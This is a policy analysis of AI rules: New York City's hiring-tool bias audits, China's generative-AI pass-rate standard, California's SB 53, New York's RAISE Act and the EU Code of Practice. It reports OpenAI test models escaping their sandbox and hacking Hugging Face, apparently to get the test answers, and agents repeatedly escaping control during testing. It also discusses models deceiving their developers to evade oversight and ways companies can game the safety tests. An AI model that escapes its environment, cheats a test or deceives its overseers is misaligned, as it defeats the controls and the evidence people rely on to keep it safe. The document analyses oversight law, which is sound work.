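The city's rules let the auditor omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, such as the one in the last row. Ratios for groups this small are unreliable. If the tool had selected one more Native American applicant, that group's ratio would have risen from 0.75 to 0.83.

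The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the separate figures. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool selects 50 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 50 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, 40%, and so do Black and white applicants. But white women and Black men each have an impact ratio of 0.6.

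Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not refer to the four-fifths rule, the convention in US employment law that a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. An employer that posts the table above has met its audit duty, and other discrimination laws determine whether the 0.75 ratio is acceptable. The audit does not cover age, so software that forwards fewer qualified applicants over 50 could still have perfect ratios.

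### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets that test under the city's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

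Two employers could therefore buy the same product and have different duties, depending on weights that applicants cannot see. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the CV and interview 30% each needs an audit, but one that gives the interview 40% and the score and CV 30% each does not.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how this discretion affected the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits much as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers drew the sample largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

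The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool fell outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public cannot tell whether an employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

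The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they could not find out why.

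They think selective publication is likely but cannot prove it. The incentive is clear enough. The largest fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, but a discrimination suit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.75 would help the applicant's lawyers. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, which reduces the risk, but applicants can still sue.

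Some employers have avoided AI hiring tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That reduces bias from software but may not reduce discrimination overall, because nobody has to audit the human recruiters who take over.

### Waiting for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

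Better call handling would only partly solve this. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and those who do know cannot tell whether the law covers it.

The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published something, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

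In its reply, the department said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more thoroughly and to consult the city's technology office, but it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because the department cannot find employers that never published an audit by reviewing published ones more thoroughly.

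The department may now be more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. He has made algorithmic decisions a priority, alongside pricing and subscriptions. The city council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

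Other states have not copied New York City's calculation. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows parts of the city's approach but requires notices instead of a bias audit, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it does not prescribe how to measure that effect.

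### China's pass rates

China began with general duties. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and contain no pass rates, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", prevent discrimination and improve the quality of their training data. Public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people also need a safety assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

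The numbers came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, whose drafting group included state institutes, universities and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a technical document written to support the Measures. An expanded version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), became national standard GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main tests are these:

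| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
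| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Companies must also reject any source of training data, such as a website, if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

The last row of the table makes the other tests harder to cheat. A chatbot that refused every question would pass the two tests above the last row, because a refusal contains none of the listed risks. But it would fail the last test, which allows at most 15 refusals in 300 questions.

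The company writes the questions itself. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130, so the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. It should update the bank at least once a month.

### Political content in the tests

The tests cover political speech as well as conventional safety. The first group of risks, headed as violations of core socialist values, includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The remaining risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property.

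A company cannot avoid politics by making its chatbot refuse to discuss it, because the questions that a general chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The rules therefore test both whether a chatbot discriminates and whether it stays within the limits of permitted speech, and they combine the results in a single pass rate.

### From the test to the filing

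Under TC260's document, the company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. It marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable, with supporting evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, at least three people must sign the report: its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of the legal part of the assessment. The company then submits the report with its filing.

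A company that fails a provision can still explain that another measure achieves the same effect, or describe how it plans to comply, and conclude that it has "partially met" the requirements. The regulator decides what to do with such a report.

The numbers are precise, but their legal status is less clear. "GB/T" denotes a recommended national standard, not a compulsory one. The 2024 document includes the pass rates as requirements in its main text. The 2025 standard does so only for the 90% rate for answers and the 5% limit for data sources, and puts the table's other figures in an appendix of reference methods. Those figures still matter if the regulator expects them in a filing, much as FDA guidance matters to a device maker seeking clearance.

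There is little independent evidence of how the tests work in practice. The Cyberspace Administration had listed 302 filed services by the end of 2024, but it does not publish their scores or the names of services it rejected. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with their own questions, and that one company had failed its first review without a clear explanation. If that is typical, the regulator does its own checks and may judge models on more than the published pass rates. The Georgetown University translators of the 2025 standard doubted in their preface that its stricter measures could be enforced, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. No outside researcher appears to have compared a company's reported pass rates with an independent test of the same model.

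### Why fix the numbers

New York specifies which number to calculate but sets no passing threshold. An outside auditor does the calculation, usually from records of real applicants. China sets thresholds but lets the company write the questions, draw the sample and judge the answers. An employer in New York can avoid reporting a bad result by deciding that the law does not apply or by not publishing the audit, while a company in China can do so by making the test easier.

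Even so, both rules give an outsider more to check than a duty to "evaluate" bias or use "appropriate" data. The Comptroller's staff could review 32 companies' audits and find specific faults because the city had set out what an audit must contain. A Chinese official can count the questions in a bank, rerun a sample and compare the result with 90%. A limit set by law also stays the same after a bad result, whereas a company that chooses its own limit, as EN 18286 allows, can propose a lower one.

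A fixed calculation also lets researchers compare employers' results and follow them from year to year, provided that employers publish them. Small companies benefit too, because they do not have to pay an expert to invent a method and defend it.

Wright and colleagues would add a minimum impact ratio to the New York law, though they accept that any figure would be arbitrary and blunt. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 must now publish evidence against itself to comply, but it has no duty to improve the tool. A minimum would create that duty. It would also give employers a stronger reason to decide that their tools are not covered, so the city would have to narrow their discretion over that decision too. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result, and requiring employers to send their audits to a single public collection.

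### Gaming, narrowness and ageing

The most familiar objection to fixing the calculation is that people change their behaviour to suit the measure. Suppose a chatbot would give acceptable answers to 89% of the questions in a very large bank, just below China's 90% pass rate. It would still pass on a random sample of 1,000 questions about one time in six. A company that drew six samples and reported the best would pass about two times in three. TC260 sets no limit on repeated draws, although the managers who sign the report take responsibility for it.

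Companies can also train their models for the test. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It does not require the company to keep that bank separate from the one used for the assessment, so the model may already have been trained on the questions it has to pass. The standard sets many exact numbers but omits the independence of test data, a principle that the FDA and the notified bodies emphasise. The regulator could largely solve this by choosing some of the questions itself and keeping them secret.

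A fixed calculation also misses whatever its rules leave out. The impact ratio compares all applicants, not just the qualified ones, so a tool that picked people by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group. The ratio can also make a large gap look small when the tool accepts most people. If a tool selects 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, above four-fifths, yet the tool rejects women four times as often as men. The auditor does not have to report confidence intervals. The 2% rule prevents misleading figures for small groups but can also keep those groups out of the audits. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

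China's 90% pass rate is an average over very different risks. A company with 2,000 questions might include 50 on discrimination against people in poor health. Its chatbot could give an unacceptable answer to all 50 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. A separate pass rate for each risk would fix this but require larger samples. TC260 also tells providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but gives no test for any of these.

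Fixed tests also become outdated. New York's definition was written before recruiters could paste a CV into a chatbot and ask for an opinion. It depends on a "simplified output" such as a score, tag or ranking, so a tool that writes a paragraph about each applicant may fall outside it. China's method of asking questions and judging the answers suits a chatbot better than an AI agent that runs software or spends money for a user, because the harm from an agent may come from its actions.

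China has partly dealt with ageing by updating the test's content while keeping its pass rates fixed. Companies should renew their questions monthly and their lists of banned keywords weekly. This keeps the test current on new subjects but does not make it harder as models improve. The 2025 standard kept the 90% pass rate from the 2024 document, so up to 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 can still be unacceptable.

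## California and New York: a legal duty to follow one's own safety framework

California law requires each large company that builds the most capable AI models to write its own safety framework, publish it, and follow it. New York will impose a similar duty from January 2027. This is almost the opposite of the approach in China, where regulators wrote one set of pass rates for every chatbot.

### How the frameworks began

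A company's safety framework usually starts by listing categories of severe risk, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. For each category, the company sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company treats the risk as serious. It then promises safeguards for models that cross a threshold, such as better protection against theft or filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each main category. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards are good enough.

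Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

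Nobody could enforce these promises, and each company chose its own limits. California's lawmakers noted that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

### What SB 53 requires

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

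Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The duty to have a framework falls only on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects:

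1. Using national standards, international standards and industry best practice.
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them.
3. Applying safeguards on the basis of those tests.
4. Reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards.
6. Updating the framework.
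7. Protecting unreleased models from theft or tampering.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes.
10. Managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

The Act sets no minimum for any of these subjects. A developer could arguably cover the fifth by explaining that it consults outside assessors when it sees a need. The Act also covers only "catastrophic" risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

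Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the technical report that companies already publish with most models. It may also redact trade secrets and security details if it describes the kind of information removed and keeps the full text for five years.

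For models that stay inside the company, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries because the Act exempts them from California's public records law.

### Incidents below the reporting threshold

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act defines four kinds of incident:

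- Theft of a model, or tampering with it, that leads to death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI software, apparently to find the answers to the test. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the breach fell below the reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

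The Act's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing for hacking. The state could therefore have asked whether the models deceived OpenAI while escaping the sandbox, though it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

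OpenAI, which lobbied against the bill in 2025, has since asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, told the reporter that such rules might be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply.

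### The penalty and who can impose it

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company with a framework duty, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% for breaches of its duties for high-risk systems. Lawmakers did not explain how to count violations, so a company that skips one safeguard for six months may have committed one violation or many.

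SB 53 contains most of the elements of an auditable duty. It identifies who owes the duty, requires published evidence, attaches a penalty and holds each company to the framework it wrote. It is weakest on who assesses compliance, because it gives no official a routine right to inspect a developer's tests. The attorney general can issue subpoenas without first showing that a breach is likely, but has to decide to open an investigation, and the Act doesn't require regular checks.

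### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it. She thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The original text defined the covered companies by how much they spent on computing. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the agreed changes replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

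| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework duty | Write, publish and comply with it | Implement, publish and adhere to it |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Broad |

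The last row, on rulemaking power, could matter most. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature. Neither can decide what a company must promise in its framework. New York has given broad rulemaking power to its Department of Financial Services, which will use it through a new office, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, so its staff are used to judging companies' own risk models. It could perhaps require thresholds that an outsider can test.

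New York's regulator may hesitate to set stricter rules, since the amendments were meant to bring the two states closer together. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the Act as closely tracking SB 53, with a few important differences. A developer that had to write a stricter framework for New York would probably use it everywhere, so a New York rule could affect what California's attorney general can enforce. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law as well.

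### What an attorney general could prove

The duty's value depends on how a developer words its promises. Two passages from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was in force when SB 53 took effect, show how much the wording can vary.

For AI that improves AI, one sign that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold is that it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" (four weeks, for example) and keeps up that pace for several months.

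Suppose OpenAI finished four new models in 16 weeks, each a big improvement on the one before. An attorney general could subpoena the training logs and test results, which would establish the dates and scores. OpenAI could dispute whether 16 weeks is "several months" and whether each step was as large as the one from o1 to o3, but both sides' experts would argue from the same records. However, this test can only be met after the acceleration has happened. The framework pairs it with an earlier warning sign, a research agent better than human scientists, which would be much harder to prove in court.

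The other passage, on release, requires a model that reaches the High threshold to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI deploys it. An attorney general could prove a breach if there were no safeguards, or if OpenAI had skipped its own review. Internal messages might show that the staff responsible thought the safeguards were inadequate. But if the review took place and the leaders concluded in good faith that a filter blocking 95% of dangerous requests was sufficient, the attorney general could not show that the framework required 99%, because it contains no figure.

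Companies sometimes announce that a model has crossed a threshold, which leaves the state with less to prove. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. An attorney general who doubted the company's response would need to prove what OpenAI had promised to do at that level and that it had not done it, but would not need to prove what the model could do.

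### Changing the promise

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. By contrast, a device maker with an FDA change control plan cannot loosen its own limits without going back to the agency.

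The 30 days allowed for publishing a change also leave a gap. A company could drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model without it on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. For most of the month, outsiders would see a release that broke the published framework, while the company would say it had already changed the rule. An attorney general could reply that the company must comply with the framework it has published, so an unpublished change does not count. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach afterwards, but no court has ruled on the question.

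Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how far a company can lawfully go in revising its own framework. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the unconditional pause. In its place, Anthropic committed to delaying development if it both led the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It explained that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe.

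Anthropic published the new text with its reasons, which is all that SB 53 requires, and its argument is a serious one. But an attorney general could have enforced the 2023 wording by checking whether the safeguards were in place when training continued, whereas the state would now have to prove what Anthropic's leaders believed about their competitors and the size of the risk.

The revision made Anthropic's promise to stop harder to enforce, but it made the company's reporting easier to check and enforce. Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, a schedule anyone can check, and to have outside reviewers examine some of the reports. It also published a roadmap of safety goals, but described them as aims it would grade itself on rather than hard commitments.

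KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. A company can also write an exception into the framework itself. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could use that clause without changing or breaching its framework.

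### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the Act took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was treating it as High as a precaution.

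The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI then broke its own framework. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving their operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

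OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

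An attorney general would have found the case unusually easy to begin, because Altman had announced that the model met the trigger and the safety report described the safeguards. The state would still have had to establish what the framework means and how autonomous the model was. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state, but they also tend to read penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, so an outsider could question its conclusion but would struggle to disprove it.

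The Act excuses a misleading statement that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI could therefore be in breach even if it honestly misread its framework, although a court would probably treat that breach as less severe.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

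### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office had served an investigative subpoena at the end of September. The opening pages of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* allege that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

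The caption of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. One likely reason is that in a nuisance case a court can order a company to change what it does, whereas under SB 53 the state can recover a capped penalty. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state wants both such an order and money. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

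The state's argument nevertheless resembles a claim under SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it does not answer the allegation that the company's public statements were misleading.

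The suit also shows how hard it is to get evidence without a right of inspection. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. OpenAI's spokesman called the company's efforts "extensive and transparent". There would be less to dispute if SB 53 had required a record of each escape and given officials the right to read it.

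Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalty, so some have turned to the Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies cannot reliably control their systems. Unlike the attorney general, a private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property.

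### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A company that promises a specific safeguard can be fined for leaving it out, while one that promises "appropriate" safeguards has a much lower risk of a fine. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor, since a company must "just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill before it passed.

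The companies' retreat from promises to pause fits this objection but does not prove it. Competition is another explanation, and the one Anthropic gave. Companies also have reasons to make specific promises, such as reassuring customers, recruiting staff who care about safety, and meeting other rules, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Defenders of the approach say it suits a technology that nobody yet knows how to regulate in detail. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own practices and publish the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* does not treat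 the Act as the final word, and calls for California to build up its capacity to evaluate models.

Publication has already made a difference. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI within days because the framework and the safety report were both public. Readers could also see exactly what Anthropic had given up and ask why. Before 2026, a company could have rewritten its policy without telling anyone, which would have done some harm to its reputation but had no legal consequences.

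Whistleblower protection also covers information that developers do not publish. A frontier developer may not punish a safety employee for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

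These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law protects other staff. They do not cover talking to the press. A vague framework also weakens them, because an engineer can report that the company skipped a promised test but cannot easily report a breach of a promise to do whatever its leaders consider sufficient. In that case the engineer would have to rely on the other ground, a specific and substantial danger, which is harder to show before anything has gone wrong.

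The duty to publish may be vulnerable to a free speech challenge. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a different California law, which requires companies to summarise their training data, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling broad enough to undo other disclosure laws. If SB 53's publication duties were struck down, a company might still have to follow its framework, but outsiders could not read it to check that the company was doing so.

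## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has imposed the same legal duties on all developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice details how to meet them. California, by contrast, can fine many of the same companies for breaking safety frameworks that they wrote themselves.

### Four duties and ten commitments

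A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots and AI agents. Article 55 covers those with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model has four duties:

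- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
- Give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks.

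Lawmakers set no measurable threshold for meeting any of these duties. Article 56 instead told the AI Office to get a code written by 2 May 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. They published the Code on 10 July, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties took effect.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns Article 55. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) divides that article's four duties into ten commitments and 32 measures. Two commitments, on reports to the AI Office and on record-keeping, support all four duties.

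| Duty | Main commitments | A detail that an official can check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | 3 | The company's report contains at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | At least once a year, the company reviews its safety framework and records any departures from it |
| Report serious incidents | 9 | The company reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved |
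| Protect the model | 6 | At least every six months, the company checks who and what can access an unreleased model's parameters |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. It is clearest on security, where the drafters could borrow established practices such as multifactor authentication and encryption, and less clear on risk, where they relied heavily on the word "appropriate".

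### What a signature is worth

Under Article 55, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. No such standard covers these duties yet. A provider that does not adhere to the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Signing the Code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard would. Signatories accept that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and doing so brings no presumption of conformity. But according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. The Commission would therefore struggle to argue that a company that had followed every measure was breaking Article 55. When setting a fine, the Commission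 must also take into account the commitments the company made under a code.

Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, unlike breaking a framework in California. A signatory that skips a measure can still argue that it fulfilled Article 55 in another way, and the drafters welcomed alternatives that work at least as well. But the signatory would have to prove this, and its signed promise to follow the Code would be evidence against it.

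The EU reduced the Code's potential legal force in July 2026. Article 56 had let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code "general validity" throughout the EU. Lawmakers removed that power, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. If the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, the Commission can still adopt binding common rules for every provider.

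The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are too small to have a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from Article 55, and officials judging Meta's alternative methods will probably compare them with the Code.

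### Acceptable risk, as the company defines it

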